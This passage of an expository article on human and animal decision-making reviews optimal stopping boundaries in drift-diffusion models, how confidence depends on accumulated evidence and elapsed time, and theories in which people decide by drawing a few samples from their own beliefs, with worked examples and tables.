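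The table below compares the boundary from the numerical solution with one that stays at its starting height of 2.2. Each figure is the share of correct choices among decisions that end at that time.

| Time | Accuracy, best boundary | Accuracy, boundary fixed at 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 94% |
| 1 | 86% | 86% |
| 3 | 73% | 78% |
| 9 | 58% | 69% |

Most of the fall in accuracy would happen even if the boundaries did not narrow. Lower accuracy in slow decisions, across a set of choices that vary in difficulty, is therefore very weak evidence that the decider lowered her standard while deliberating.

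The result about pooled decisions holds for one decider whose prior matches the problems she meets. It can fail when different kinds of problem are compared, because someone may take a long time to choose a house and still choose well. It can also fail when different people are compared. On puzzles that tempt people to a quick wrong answer, those who respond faster tend to be wrong more often. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that this follows from their model if impulsive people have a higher cost of time than reflective ones. The slower people then have different boundaries from the faster ones and are more accurate.

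### Any boundary can be the best one

So far we have assumed that the cost of time is constant. If it can change, optimal stopping hardly restricts behavior. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that any boundary, whether it falls, rises or zigzags, is optimal for some cost of time. This holds whether or not the decider knows the size of the difference.

The proof, in their *Online Appendix to Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (2018), allows the decider to stop only at a finite list of moments. At each moment, she gains less by waiting the further ahead one option is, so her best rule is to stop when the lead exceeds some cut-off. The proof sets the cost of waiting equal to what a decider exactly at the desired cut-off expects to gain from it. She is then indifferent, while anyone with a larger lead stops and anyone with a smaller lead continues. Working backwards from the last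 moment fixes the cost at every step.

For example, a fixed boundary requires the cost of time to fall. In the late-time formula with σ₀ = α = 1, the boundary on accumulated evidence is 1/(2c(1 + t)). To keep it at 1, the cost per unit of time would have to be 0.05 at time 9, 0.025 at time 19 and 0.0125 at time 39. The diner would have to find a minute of indecision about half as tiresome each time the elapsed time doubled, which seems unlikely at lunch, though not impossible.

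The shape of the boundary, fixed or narrowing, does not by itself prove that people stop well or badly. As Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge, the model makes predictions only because it combines optimal stopping with specific assumptions about beliefs and costs. A test of the theory therefore needs to fix the prior and the cost in advance, or at least restrict them.

### Do people lower their standard?

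Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, instead assumed that their subjects stopped optimally and worked out which cost of time would explain their behaviour. Two monkeys had judged the direction of moving dots, in 2,615 and 3,534 trials. The human data came from the six observers in Palmer's experiment, with about 560 trials each. The strength of the motion varied from trial to trial, and the subjects did not know it in advance.

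Drugowitsch and colleagues inferred the standard that a subject applied at each moment from how often decisions made at that moment were right. If decisions at 600 milliseconds are right 80 per cent of the time, a well-calibrated subject must have been 80 per cent sure when making them. They then calculated how much another moment would have to cost for this to be the best time to stop. The inferred cost was roughly constant at first, then rose after about 400 milliseconds in one monkey and 650 in the other. In the human observers it dipped briefly, then rose more gently.

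By the theorem above, we can always find some cost function, so the rising curve cannot by itself confirm that subjects stop optimally. The monkeys' training also makes the curve harder to interpret. The experimenters delayed the reward for quick answers until a minimum time had passed, so deciding early did not bring the juice sooner, and the cost began to rise near that time in both animals. But the cost also rose in the human observers, who had no such delay.

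The estimated boundary is more direct evidence. Drugowitsch and colleagues let the boundary take almost any smooth shape and compared this model with one that had a fixed boundary. The flexible model did better for all eight subjects, even after a penalty for its eight or nine extra parameters. Palmer and colleagues had found that a fixed boundary fitted the human data quite well, but they used only accuracy and average response times. Drugowitsch and colleagues used the full distribution of response times, including those for errors. Their fixed-boundary model was the simplest available, with three parameters and a drift rate that did not vary between trials of the same difficulty. It could not produce slow errors, and any model that could would probably have fitted better.

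Risk aversion is a possible alternative explanation, but in a task where an answer is either right or wrong, it can only change how much an error matters compared with time. Drugowitsch and colleagues repeated the analysis with no penalty for errors, a penalty equal to the reward, and one twice as large, and the cost of time rose in each case.

An *urgency signal* would be hard to tell apart from a narrowing boundary. If each option has its own accumulator and the signal adds the same growing push to both, the leader needs less evidence to reach a fixed threshold, just as if the boundary had narrowed. Drugowitsch and colleagues treat the two as equivalent, and predict that the push should be the same on easy and hard trials because an optimal decider needs to know only her current belief and the time. *Urgency gating* instead multiplies the accumulated evidence by a growing signal, as *Of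 monkeys and men* illustrates, so a small lead late in a decision counts as much as a large one early on.

Fudenberg and colleagues tested their model on existing data from 39 hungry people who chose between snack foods they had already rated. If the rating difference gives the drift rate, the boundary at each moment can be calculated from the ratio of right to wrong choices then. They fitted a boundary of the form 1/(g + ht), which is constant over time when h is zero. For 36 of the 39 people, h was significantly greater than zero. This curve also fitted better than an exponentially falling boundary for 30 of them.

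The raw choices give weaker support. Only 12 of the 39 participants took significantly different times over right and wrong choices, although all 12 were faster when they were right. Another seven were slower on average when they were right, but not significantly. Each person made only 100 choices, so there were few errors to compare. The fit also treats the ratings as exact measures of value. If two pairs of snacks have the same rating difference but one pair is easier to choose between, accuracy will fall with time even under a fixed boundary. In 2020, the same three economists and the econometrician Whitney Newey addressed part of this problem by developing a statistical test of whether a set of choices and response times could have come from a drift-diffusion model with any boundary.

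Variation in the drift rate is the most serious alternative to a narrowing boundary, because it also makes errors slow and late decisions less accurate. Hawkins, Forstmann and colleagues (2015), in *Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making*, compared the two, along with urgency gating, on data from perceptual tasks. Bhui (2019), in *Testing Optimal Timing in Value-Linked Decision Making*, calls this the most comprehensive comparison up to then and reports that it mostly favored a fixed boundary. But the best model varied a lot between studies, and a narrowing boundary improved the fit in several of them. A 2016 study by Voskuilen and colleagues also favored a fixed boundary, and showed that the rate of narrowing is hard to estimate when the other parameters can vary between trials. Comparisons of ordinary accumulation with urgency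 gating, including one by Evans, Hawkins and colleagues (2017) in *The computations that support simple decision-making*, have generally favored ordinary accumulation. There is some evidence of urgency, however, in monkeys that work for well-defined rewards.

One reason for the mixed results may be that most perceptual experiments pay the same for every right answer. A hard trial is then worth as much as an easy one, so the decider has only the weaker of the two reasons to lower her standard. Bhui designed an experiment that gives deciders both reasons. Participants saw 100 dots, some moving left, some moving right and the rest at random, and earned money in proportion to the number moving in the direction they chose. When the two groups were nearly equal, the choice was hard and had little effect on earnings. Bhui drew the number in each group from a normal distribution with mean 25 and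 standard deviation 7, and told participants this, giving them the prior that the theory assumes.

Twenty-three students at Caltech completed 200 trials each. Bhui fitted a fixed boundary and two narrowing ones to each student's choices and response times. The narrowing boundaries were the late-time formula of Fudenberg and colleagues and a curve of the same general shape with one more free parameter. A narrowing boundary fitted best for 21 of the 23 students. For 16 of these, the best fit was the formula, which has no more parameters than the fixed boundary. All three models predicted average response times and accuracy about equally well. The fixed boundary did worse because it predicted more very long decisions than the students made, particularly when the two groups of dots were nearly equal.

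Accuracy also fell by about one percentage point for each extra second, after allowing for the size of the difference. The effect is small, but decisions took about four seconds on average and some lasted more than twenty.

The experiment is probably the best evidence that people narrow their boundary when a slow decision is a sign that little is at stake. But Bhui did not let the drift rate vary between trials beyond what the dots implied, because the extra parameter would have made the boundary harder to identify. The long response times also raise doubts, since Ratcliff and Rouder meant their model for decisions of about a second or less. The formula is only accurate late in a decision. When delay carries only a small penalty, it sets the early boundary much too high, so data that fit the formula well may not fit the optimal boundary as well. The participants were also Caltech students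 who knew what a normal distribution was.

Even people who lower their standard may do it too slowly. Bhui describes a 2016 experiment by Oud and colleagues in which participants chose the larger of two sets of twinkling dots and earned more for larger sets. The experimenters gave each person a deadline based on that person's own earlier behavior. The deadlines gave no new information about the dots, yet they raised earnings, which should not happen if people already stop at the best time. The gain was only about 15 cents on an average payment of $18.29, so people seem to have been close to the optimum.

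A deadline is itself a reason to lower the standard, since an answer that comes too late is worth nothing. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav, 2026) shows how easily a model can lead researchers to misinterpret the result. It reanalyzes an experiment in which 22 people had 750 milliseconds to choose between two pairs of images, each worth a known amount of money. The original researchers had fitted a model in which each boundary stayed fixed during the decision, and had concluded that people set a lower boundary for hard choices than for easy ones. That would be odd, because someone who already knew a choice was hard would also know a good deal about which options were better.

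Ritz and colleagues found that a boundary that narrows with time, regardless of difficulty, could explain the pattern instead. Hard choices take longer, so they end when the boundary is lower. A model with a fixed boundary can represent this only as a lower boundary on hard trials. A leaky competing accumulator, in which the evidence totals decay and suppress each other, also reproduced the data without adjusting to difficulty. It fitted better than the best drift-diffusion model, although its boundary could also narrow.

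They checked their method by simulating people who kept a fixed boundary, and found that the comparison was still biased toward a narrowing one. The bias was about a tenth of the difference they had found in the real data, so it does not overturn their conclusion, but a small advantage for a narrowing boundary in other studies could come from the comparison method alone.

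## How confidence depends on evidence and elapsed time

In the fixed-boundary model, the diner knows how much the options differ, so a given total of evidence makes her equally confident however long she took to gather it. If she doesn't know how much they differ, the time taken is a clue to how hard the choice is, so her confidence should depend on time as well as evidence.

Write θ for the amount by which the soup is better, and suppose that her prior belief about θ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. After a time t, the accumulated evidence x equals θt plus noise with variance t. Because precisions add, her belief now has

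mean x/(1 + t) and variance 1/(1 + t)

Her confidence in the soup is the share of this belief that lies above zero. That share depends only on how many standard deviations separate the mean from zero, so

confidence = Φ(x/√(1 + t))

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution: Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table follows a diner whose evidence stands at 2.

| Time | Best estimate of the difference | Precision of the belief | Confidence | Evidence she would need to be 92% sure |
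|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 92% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 84% | 2.8 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 9 | 75% | 4.2 |
| 24 | 0.08 | 25 | 66% | 7.1 |

Two units of evidence after one unit of time suggest that the soup is much better. The same total after eight units of time suggests a small difference, and when the difference is small, noise can easily make the total favor the wrong lunch. She is therefore less sure which lunch is better, even though the precision of her belief has risen from 2 to 9 and she knows the size of the difference much more exactly.

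Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions*, point out that the same calculation applies whether or not the diner chooses when to stop. However, confidence changes differently with time in the two cases. If she waits for the evidence to reach a boundary of 2, she is less confident in her slower decisions. If a bell stops her instead, her evidence can keep growing. When the soup is better by 1, the evidence averages 1 after one unit of time and 8 after eight, and totals of that size would make her 76 and 99.6 per cent sure that it is better.

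### Do people and monkeys use the time?

Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014), in *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time*, tested this on six people. Participants watched dots move up or down, with a motion strength that varied from trial to trial, and answered when ready with a single eye movement to one of two long bars. The choice of bar showed the direction they had chosen, and where the eye landed along it showed how certain they were. Kiani and colleagues collected both in one movement to try to ensure that the choice and the confidence rested on the same evidence.

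Participants were more confident when the motion was stronger, at any given response time, and less confident when they had taken longer, at any given motion strength. The effect of time held for both errors and correct answers. It also held when the experimenters repeated an identical sequence of dots, so chance differences in the display do not explain it. Five of the six participants were more confident in their errors when the motion was stronger. Signal detection theory, which derives confidence from the strength of the evidence alone, predicts the opposite, because strong upward motion seldom produces much evidence for "down". Response time can explain this result, since errors come faster when the motion is strong.

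A correlation between slow responses and low confidence could arise if something else, such as a lapse of attention, caused both. Kiani and colleagues therefore tried to lengthen some decisions without making them harder. On half of the trials with the weakest motion or none, they replayed the most recent frames in reverse order for 160 milliseconds, which roughly cancelled the evidence from those frames. Across five people, this delayed responses by about 223 milliseconds on average. Accuracy did not change detectably over 1,395 trials, which were enough to detect a change of 4.5 percentage points. Confidence fell by about as much as expected from the longer response times.

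The reversed frames contained no information about how hard the display was, so the participants seem to have mistaken the lost time for a sign of difficulty. The cancellation was only approximate, because it did not remove noise inside the brain, and accuracy tended to be slightly lower. But for four of the five participants, confidence fell by more than the decline in accuracy could explain.

The evidence from monkeys is less direct. In Kiani and Shadlen (2009), *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, two monkeys watched moving dots for between 100 and 900 milliseconds. After a delay, a third target appeared on half of the trials, a sure bet that always gave about 80 per cent of the usual reward. The monkeys chose it more often when the motion had been weak or brief. When they declined it, they were right more often than on trials where it wasn't offered, at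 almost every motion strength and duration. They must therefore have been responding to how sure they were on that trial, and not only to how hard the display was. A model that computes the odds of being right from both evidence and time reproduced their behavior and also fit the recordings from their parietal cortex. But the experimenters set the viewing time, so the monkeys grew more confident as time passed, and the task did not separate the effect of time from the effect of evidence the way the reversed frames did.

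### Evidence that arrives after the choice

Elapsed time cannot fully explain confidence, because the strength of the motion affects confidence even among decisions that take equally long. A model with a single total moving between two boundaries cannot account for this, since all decisions of the same duration end with the same evidence. Kiani and colleagues instead used two accumulators, as in a race model, with noise that is only partly anticorrelated. The further the losing accumulator lags behind, the more confident the person should be.

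In 2010, Timothy Pleskac and Jerome Busemeyer proposed another solution. Their *two-stage dynamic signal detection* model keeps the drift-diffusion model's single running total of evidence, but the total continues to change after the choice, and the person bases their confidence on its final value. The person sees some of this later evidence during the non-decision time, too late for it to affect the choice. Calder-Travis and colleagues estimate this delay at about 300 milliseconds for judgments about flickering dots.

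Suppose that the diner knows the options differ by 1, that her noise and boundary are also 1, and that evidence keeps arriving for half a unit of time after she chooses. At the moment of choice she is 88 per cent sure, whether she is right or wrong. The later evidence tends to favour the better option. After a correct choice her total rises to 1.5 on average, which corresponds to 95 per cent confidence, and after an error it falls to 0.5, or 73 per cent. She therefore ends up less confident in her errors than in her correct choices.

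The same process produces changes of mind. If she switches whenever the total ends up on the other side of zero, she reverses about 4 per cent of her choices. About two-thirds of these reversals correct an error, so her accuracy rises from 88.1 to 89.4 per cent. *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* (2016) reports an experiment in which people moved a handle to show both a direction and a level of confidence. They changed direction mid-movement on a small share of trials, and they revised their confidence more often than their choice. A single stream of evidence could explain the first answer and both kinds of revision.

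The timing of the confidence report also helps explain a disagreement about errors. Sanders and colleagues found in 2016 that people are less confident in their errors when the task is easier, whereas Kiani and colleagues had found the opposite. Sanders and colleagues asked for confidence after the choice. Calder-Travis and colleagues explain that errors on easy problems come quickly, so elapsed time lowers confidence only slightly, and confidence is high if people report it at once. But an easy problem also produces strong evidence against the error over the next few tenths of a second, which lowers confidence reported later.

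The two-stage model explains the effect of time on confidence less well. If the drift rate is the same on every trial, the evidence that arrives after a choice is unrelated to how long the choice took. Pleskac and Busemeyer therefore let the drift rate vary from trial to trial. A high drift rate produces a quick choice and then strong support for it, so quick choices end with more confidence. The model then correctly predicts that confidence is lower after slower choices, but they found that the predicted link is weaker than the one their participants showed.

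### Measuring insight

The usual measure of people's insight into their own accuracy is the *M-ratio*, which is meta-d′ divided by d′. d′ measures how well a person tells the stimuli apart, and meta-d′ measures, on the same scale, how well their confidence separates correct answers from errors. *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* (Desender, Vermeylen and Verguts, 2022) shows that the ratio also depends on caution. People in a hurry make many errors because they stop too early, and those errors are easy to notice.

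They instead propose the *v-ratio*, the drift rate after the choice divided by the drift rate before it. At 0, the later evidence is pure noise, so confidence does not help tell errors from correct answers. At 1, evidence after the choice is as good as evidence before it. With a v-ratio of 0.5, the diner's average total would rise only to 1.25 after a correct choice and fall only to 0.75 after an error.

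In one experiment, 32 people judged dots of constant difficulty, with instructions to be fast in some blocks and accurate in others. The M-ratio was 0.74 in the speed blocks and 0.51 in the accuracy blocks. The fitted decision boundary was higher in the accuracy blocks (1.63, against 1.29), while the v-ratio did not change significantly. Taken alone, the M-ratio would suggest that people judge their own accuracy better when they hurry. In four further datasets, with 430 people and no instructions about speed, more cautious people again had lower M-ratios but not lower v-ratios. The v-ratio depends on the model being right, particularly its assumption that people keep sampling until they rate their confidence.

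### One process for choice and confidence

Calder-Travis and colleagues asked whether the drift-diffusion model could account for confidence without a second accumulator. They tested it on the hardest case for such a model, in which every trial is equally difficult. The only reason to consult the clock is then that a person may process the same display better on some trials than on others. If the drift rate has mean v and standard deviation η across trials, the evidence after a time t has variance s²t + η²t², and the calculation that earlier gave log-odds of 2mx/s² now gives

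log-odds = 2vx / (s² + η²t)

If η is zero, elapsed time again has no effect on confidence for a given amount of evidence. With v = s = 1 and η = 0.5, a person with accumulated evidence of 2 is 96 per cent sure at time 1 and 79 per cent sure at time 8.

Forty-eight people judged which of two flickering fields had more dots on average, over 640 trials each, and then rated their confidence. In half of the blocks they answered when they liked, and in the other half they had to answer when the display ended, at a random moment. Calder-Travis and colleagues preregistered four predictions, and all held. When people chose when to stop, confidence fell with response time, and this relationship was more negative than when the display set the time. The other two predictions came from the boundary. At the moment of choice the accumulated evidence equals the boundary, whatever path it took, so early flickers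 in the number of dots should hardly affect confidence once response time is known. Flickers in the last 300 milliseconds or so arrive too late to affect the choice and should count fully. The late flickers did have the larger effect, and the early ones mattered more when the display set the time.

They then compared ten versions of the model, which differed in whether the drift rate varied, whether the boundary narrowed, and how people read their confidence. The best version let people penalize time by a wrong amount, and the fitted penalty was too large. They estimated that this version described about 77 per cent of the population. The oversized penalty also explains why, to their surprise, more time made people more accurate but no more confident when the display set the viewing time. In the formula above, evidence grows on average in proportion to time. When η is large, the divisor does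 too, so confidence levels off.

This version had a fixed boundary and a constant drift rate, which is hard to reconcile with the choices, because errors were slower than correct answers when people answered freely. Calder-Travis and colleagues had fitted only the confidence ratings. When they simulated choices from the fitted model, accuracy was the same at all response times, whereas the participants' accuracy fell as they took longer. They suspect that fitting all the data together would give more support to varying drift. Some of the penalty for elapsed time would then be justified, though their calibrated version with varying drift still predicted too small a penalty.

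*dynConfiR* (Hellmann, Zehetleitner and Rausch, 2026) describes a software package of the same name that fits choices, response times and confidence ratings together. It computes their joint probability on each trial, so one set of parameters has to account for all three. The package includes the two-stage model, several race models and a more general model called dynaViTE. In dynaViTE, a second process runs alongside the decision process and gathers evidence about how clear the stimulus is, such as its brightness or contour, but not about which answer is right. A person can then be confident because the picture was clear, even if the evidence for the choice was modest.

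In earlier comparisons, models with accumulation after the choice outperformed those without it, even when people reported choice and confidence in a single response. This weakens the case for a second accumulator, since people may settle on an answer and keep sampling for a moment before they make the eye movement that reports it. But the package does not include the model of Kiani and colleagues, and all of its models assume fixed boundaries, so it cannot show how much of the link between time and confidence comes from a narrowing boundary.

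### Stopping when confidence suffices

In the models described so far, the evidence ends the decision and the decider works out her confidence afterwards. In the *confidence-driven drift-diffusion model*, she instead tracks her confidence while she deliberates, using both her estimates and their precision, and stops when it reaches a target. Its proponents argue that two choices can have the same estimated gap between options but different precision, so a boundary on the gap alone would end one with high confidence and the other with low confidence. A confidence target also extends easily to choices among more than two options, because a person can be 90 per cent sure that one dish out of five is the best.

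The last column of the table above gives the evidence boundary for a constant target of 92 per cent. This boundary widens over time to keep accuracy the same across response times. If the two lunches are exactly equal, however, the average wait for any target above about 84 per cent is infinite, because the boundary widens as fast as the noise spreads. The model therefore lowers the target as time passes.

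The best decider in the uncertain-difference model also accepts lower confidence as time passes, so her accuracy falls the longer she takes. In that model, evidence and elapsed time together determine confidence, so a falling confidence target and a boundary on evidence are equivalent and predict the same choices and response times. They stop being equivalent when the decider has better information about some options than others, or when there are more than two options.

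### Response time as a stand-in for confidence

If confidence falls as response time rises, experimenters might measure response time instead of asking about confidence. That would be useful with infants and animals, who cannot fill in a rating scale. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026) tried this in *Response Time as a Proxy for Decision Confidence*, using 16 datasets with 536 people, all from perceptual tasks with constant difficulty within each condition. They computed meta-d′ from the confidence ratings, then again from response times, treating faster responses as more confident.

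| Used to separate correct answers from errors | Average meta-d′ |
|---|---|
| Response time | 0.63 |
| Confidence rating | 0.95 |
| Both together | 1.08 |

Response time carried about two-thirds as much information about accuracy as confidence did. People whose confidence ratings distinguished their correct answers from their errors well also tended to have response times that did so, with a correlation of 0.42. When Miyoshi and colleagues corrected for measurement error, in the ten datasets that allowed it, the correlation rose to 0.88. Part of the correlation reflects skill at the task, and the uncorrected figure falls to 0.29 when skill is held constant.

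Response time was a weaker guide to confidence when people gave low ratings, and other experiments suggest it could also mislead. In the study by Desender and colleagues, people took 832 milliseconds on average in the accuracy blocks and 650 in the speed blocks, but they were slightly more confident in the accuracy blocks. Anyone who inferred confidence from response time would conclude the opposite. The same mistake is possible whenever the experimenter sets the time, or when people hurry so much that their errors are faster than their correct answers.

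In 13 of the 16 datasets, response time helped to predict accuracy even when the confidence rating was known. It would not help if ratings were perfectly Bayesian, because they would already take time into account. Among decisions with the same rating, the slower ones were more often wrong, as if people lowered their confidence too little as time passed. Calder-Travis and colleagues concluded that people lower it too much. Both findings can be right if ratings are noisy, because a noisy rating leaves out some of the person's evidence, and response time still carries information about that evidence.

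### Where reports depart from the formula

Some apparent departures come from how experimenters sort the data. Take all decisions that end with evidence of 2 at time 1, when the diner is 92 per cent sure. If her prior is right, 92 per cent of them are correct. But 98 per cent are correct when the true difference between the options is 1, and only 73 per cent when it is 0.25. An experimenter who separates easy problems from hard ones will therefore find the diner underconfident on the easy ones and overconfident on the hard ones, although she has made no mistake. Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and Pouget (2014), in *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making*, show that confidence and accuracy rarely match when accuracy is computed for one fixed stimulus. The comparison has to pool difficulties in the proportions the decider expects.

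People also show this *hard-easy effect* when experimenters compare whole tasks. Drugowitsch and colleagues suggest that this happens because participants expect a different mix of difficulties from the one the experimenter uses. Suppose the diner expects differences with a variance of 1 but meets only differences of 0.25, and stops at a boundary of 2. She is right 73 per cent of the time, but her confidence under the formula stays above 73 per cent until about time 9. Her decisions take 3.7 units of time on average, so she is overconfident in most of them and underconfident only in the slowest. Calder-Travis and colleagues defend the oversized time penalty in a similar way. They argue that their participants applied the right formula with the wrong inputs, because without feedback on individual trials they could not learn how much the quality of their evidence varied.

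The defense is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because wrong expectations could explain many different errors. Calder-Travis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether people are miscalibrated Bayesians or are using a good rule of thumb. They also used only the order of each person's ratings, so they did not test whether people who say they are 80 per cent sure are right 80 per cent of the time. A stricter test would give people feedback and check whether the time penalty moves toward the correct value.

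Wrong beliefs about difficulty do not easily explain differences in confidence between groups of people. *Gender and anxiety reveal distinct computational sources of underconfidence* (Katyal and Fleming, 2026) combined four datasets with 1,447 participants. People with more anxiety symptoms were less confident, and women were less confident than men. Among people who took longer to rate their confidence, the gap for anxiety was wider and the gap for gender was narrower. In a two-stage model, both groups needed more evidence to give the same rating, but only the anxious group's evidence after the choice was biased against their own answers. On this model, more time to reflect would make an anxious person's confidence less accurate. But the study compared different people and did not control how long they took, so it cannot establish that asking anxious people to rate their confidence sooner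 would help.

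## Samples drawn from the mind: how many, and how independent

In most of the experiments so far, the samples came from a screen. The diner has no such source, yet she takes several seconds to choose and might choose differently if asked again tomorrow. According to one family of theories, she draws her samples from memory or from her own beliefs.

Suppose someone choosing between soup and a sandwich thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the soup would be better. Each sample is an imagined case, such as one in which the soup arrives hot and the sandwich is a little dry, so the soup is better. Cases come to mind as often as she believes them likely, so the soup is better in about seven out of ten. She treats each case as a piece of evidence, as she would a glimpse of moving dots when judging their direction.

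She may have to do this because she cannot calculate the 70 per cent directly. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) points out that exact reasoning about probabilities soon becomes unmanageable. Six variables, for example, can be causally connected in more than 3 million ways. Statisticians often get round this by drawing a limited number of cases at random.

Samples drawn from a person's own beliefs give her no new information about her options. Suppose she is choosing between soup and a sandwich, and her belief about the difference in their value has variance V. If she estimates the difference by averaging n independent samples from that belief, and the belief is well founded, her mean squared error is V(1 + 1/n). This is 2V with one sample and 1.2V with five, and it never falls below V. Thinking longer gives her a more accurate estimate of the belief's mean but does not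 reduce the belief's variance.

Someone who has drawn only two or three samples from a belief has a poor idea of how wide the belief is, since the samples may agree by chance. Her reported uncertainty should therefore predict her errors better when she has had more time to draw samples. Lengyel and colleagues found that the correlation between error and reported uncertainty rose with viewing time in their experiment with tilted line segments. They take this as evidence that their five participants were sampling from a belief.

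### When one sample is enough

Vul and colleagues ask how many samples a person should draw before choosing. If the diner chooses the option that most of her samples favor, and q is the chance that most favor the soup, she is right with probability 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). With one sample, q is 0.7, so she is right 58 per cent of the time. Unlimited sampling would raise this only to 70 per cent, because the sandwich is better three times in ten.

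Now suppose she makes many such choices in a row, and each sample takes one unit of time. The last two columns of the table show how many correct choices she makes per 1,000 units of time, depending on how long she takes to act on a choice and move on to the next.

| Samples | Majority favors the soup | Correct choices | Correct per 1,000 units, acting takes 5 | Correct per 1,000 units, acting takes 100 |
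|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 70% | 58% | 97 | 5.74 |
| 3 | 78% | 61% | 77 | 5.96 |
| 5 | 84% | 63% | 63 | 6.05 |
| 7 | 87% | 65% | 54 | 6.07 |
| 9 | 90% | 66% | 47 | 6.06 |

When acting takes 5 units, one sample earns more than three. Guessing at random earns slightly more still, because a wrong choice loses her only time. If a wrong choice lost as much as a right one earned, guessing would earn nothing on average, and three samples would earn slightly more than one. When acting takes 100 units, three samples earn more than one and seven earn the most, although anything from three to nine earns nearly as much.

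The diner does not know in advance that her belief is 0.7. Vul and colleagues therefore average over all strengths of belief from 0.5 to 1, treating each as equally likely. One sample then gives 66.7 per cent correct choices, three give 70 per cent and unlimited sampling gives 75 per cent. The first sample provides two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. If errors carry no penalty, one sample is best when acting takes between 3 and 39 times as long as drawing a sample. If the penalty equals the reward, one sample is best when acting takes up to 9 times as long.

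Vul and colleagues suggest that a ratio near 10 is reasonable for laboratory tasks, because a trial lasts a few seconds and considering one possibility may take a few hundred milliseconds. They say this estimate is speculative, and their conclusion depends on it. A person who makes one important decision a day has a much higher ratio and should think longer.

When Vul and colleagues modeled a person who stops sampling at a boundary instead of after a fixed number of samples, the best boundary led to about the same number of samples on average.

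The best number of samples grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of options. Response times follow the same pattern, known as Hick's law. In the model, accuracy still falls as options are added, because the extra samples do not make up for the harder choice. Vul and colleagues note that people also become less accurate with more options when an experiment controls neither their speed nor their accuracy.

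The argument for taking few samples fails when a rare outcome matters a great deal. A player of Russian roulette who imagines one pull of the trigger has a five in six chance of not thinking of the bullet, and after three imagined pulls the chance is still 58 per cent. Vul and colleagues suggest that people might imagine extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants, which would also explain why vivid dangers seem more likely than they are.

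### Evidence for few samples

When Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people in 2006 how long a cake would bake if it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes, the median answer was close to the best Bayesian prediction, but individual answers varied about as widely as the range of baking times possible under the model. This spread looks more like each person drew one or a few samples, since the answers would have clustered around the best prediction if everyone had calculated it.

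In a study of category learning, more than 100 people learned to sort items into two groups and then classified seven new ones. Their average answers matched a model that weighs every possible rule, but each person's seven answers were consistent with using one or a few rules throughout.

In 2008, Michael Mozer and colleagues suggested that the cake result might arise because each person remembers only a few cakes and answers from those, without sampling from a wider belief. Vul and colleagues found that a person's repeated guesses about the price of a product, such as a diamond ring, varied less than actual prices did. This doesn't settle the question, because a person who reuses old samples would produce the same pattern as one with a narrow belief. Better evidence comes from an earlier experiment, in which two guesses by the same person differed more as the time between them increased,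 whereas someone who knew only a few cases should keep giving similar answers.

People also seem to draw more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues reanalyzed 25 published experiments in which people repeatedly predicted which of two outcomes would occur. They calculated an effective number of samples from how often people chose the likelier outcome, and this number correlated at 0.61 with the money at stake. The experiments differed in many other ways, and the calculation assumes that people sample, so the correlation is more a consistency check than a test of the sampling account.

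Vul and colleagues limit the claim to some of what people do. Graded judgments, such as how similar two things are, seem to draw on more of the belief distribution, and simple movements often come close to the Bayesian ideal.

### Successive samples that resemble one another

So far the samples have been independent, which is unrealistic. To draw an independent sample, the mind would already need to know how probable every possibility is. And what comes to mind next usually depends on what came to mind last. Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023), in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, build a model around this dependence.

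Suppose a person briefly sees 24 dots and believes there were about 24, give or take a few. The sampler starts at some number, say 30, and compares it with a nearby one, such as 28. If 28 is more probable, the sampler moves there. If 28 is less probable, the sampler may still move there, with a chance that depends on how the two probabilities compare. Over many steps, it visits each number roughly in proportion to the probability the person gives it, although each step compares only two numbers. Zhu and colleagues use a more elaborate version, in which several samplers run in parallel and some make longer jumps. Each new sample arrives after a random delay, so response time depends on the number of samples.

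The same samples serve several purposes:

- To estimate the number of dots, the person draws a fixed number of samples and reports the latest.
- To give a range, the person also draws a fixed number and reports a low and a high one. The second and fourth of five samples in order of size would make a 60 per cent interval.
- To decide whether there were more than 25 dots, the person counts samples above and below 25, and stops when one side leads by a set number. The simulations use a lead of 6 when accuracy matters and 2 when speed does.
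- To judge a probability, the person takes the share of samples that fit and adjusts it toward the middle.

The adjustment comes from an earlier model, *The Bayesian Sampler*, which Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater published in 2020. If five out of five samples lie above 25, it would be rash to be certain that the value is above 25. Adding one imaginary sample on each side of 25 changes the estimate from 5/5 to 6/7, or 86 per cent.

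Confidence in a choice works in the same way. Suppose a person needs a lead of 2 to choose and starts with one imaginary sample on each side. If they stop after two samples, they are 75 per cent confident. If they stop after 10, the tally must be 6 to 4 and they are 58 per cent confident. If they stop after 100, it must be 51 to 49 and they are 51 per cent confident. At a fixed boundary, people are therefore less confident in slower choices, just as when the diner did not know how much the two lunches differed.

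### What dependence does to precision

When samples resemble their neighbors, each adds less than a full sample of information. Statisticians describe the loss with an *effective sample size*, the number of independent samples that would give an equally precise average. For a long series of n samples it is

effective sample size = n / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

where ρ₁ is the correlation between neighbors, ρ₂ the correlation between samples two steps apart, and so on. In the simplest case, a first-order process, each sample depends directly only on the one before it. If neighbors then correlate at 0.5, samples two steps apart correlate at 0.25, and samples three steps apart at 0.125. These add up to 1, so the divisor is 3, and 30 samples carry the information of about 10. In the simulations of Zhu and colleagues the effective size averages 16.8 per cent of the number drawn, so 30 samples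 count as about 5.

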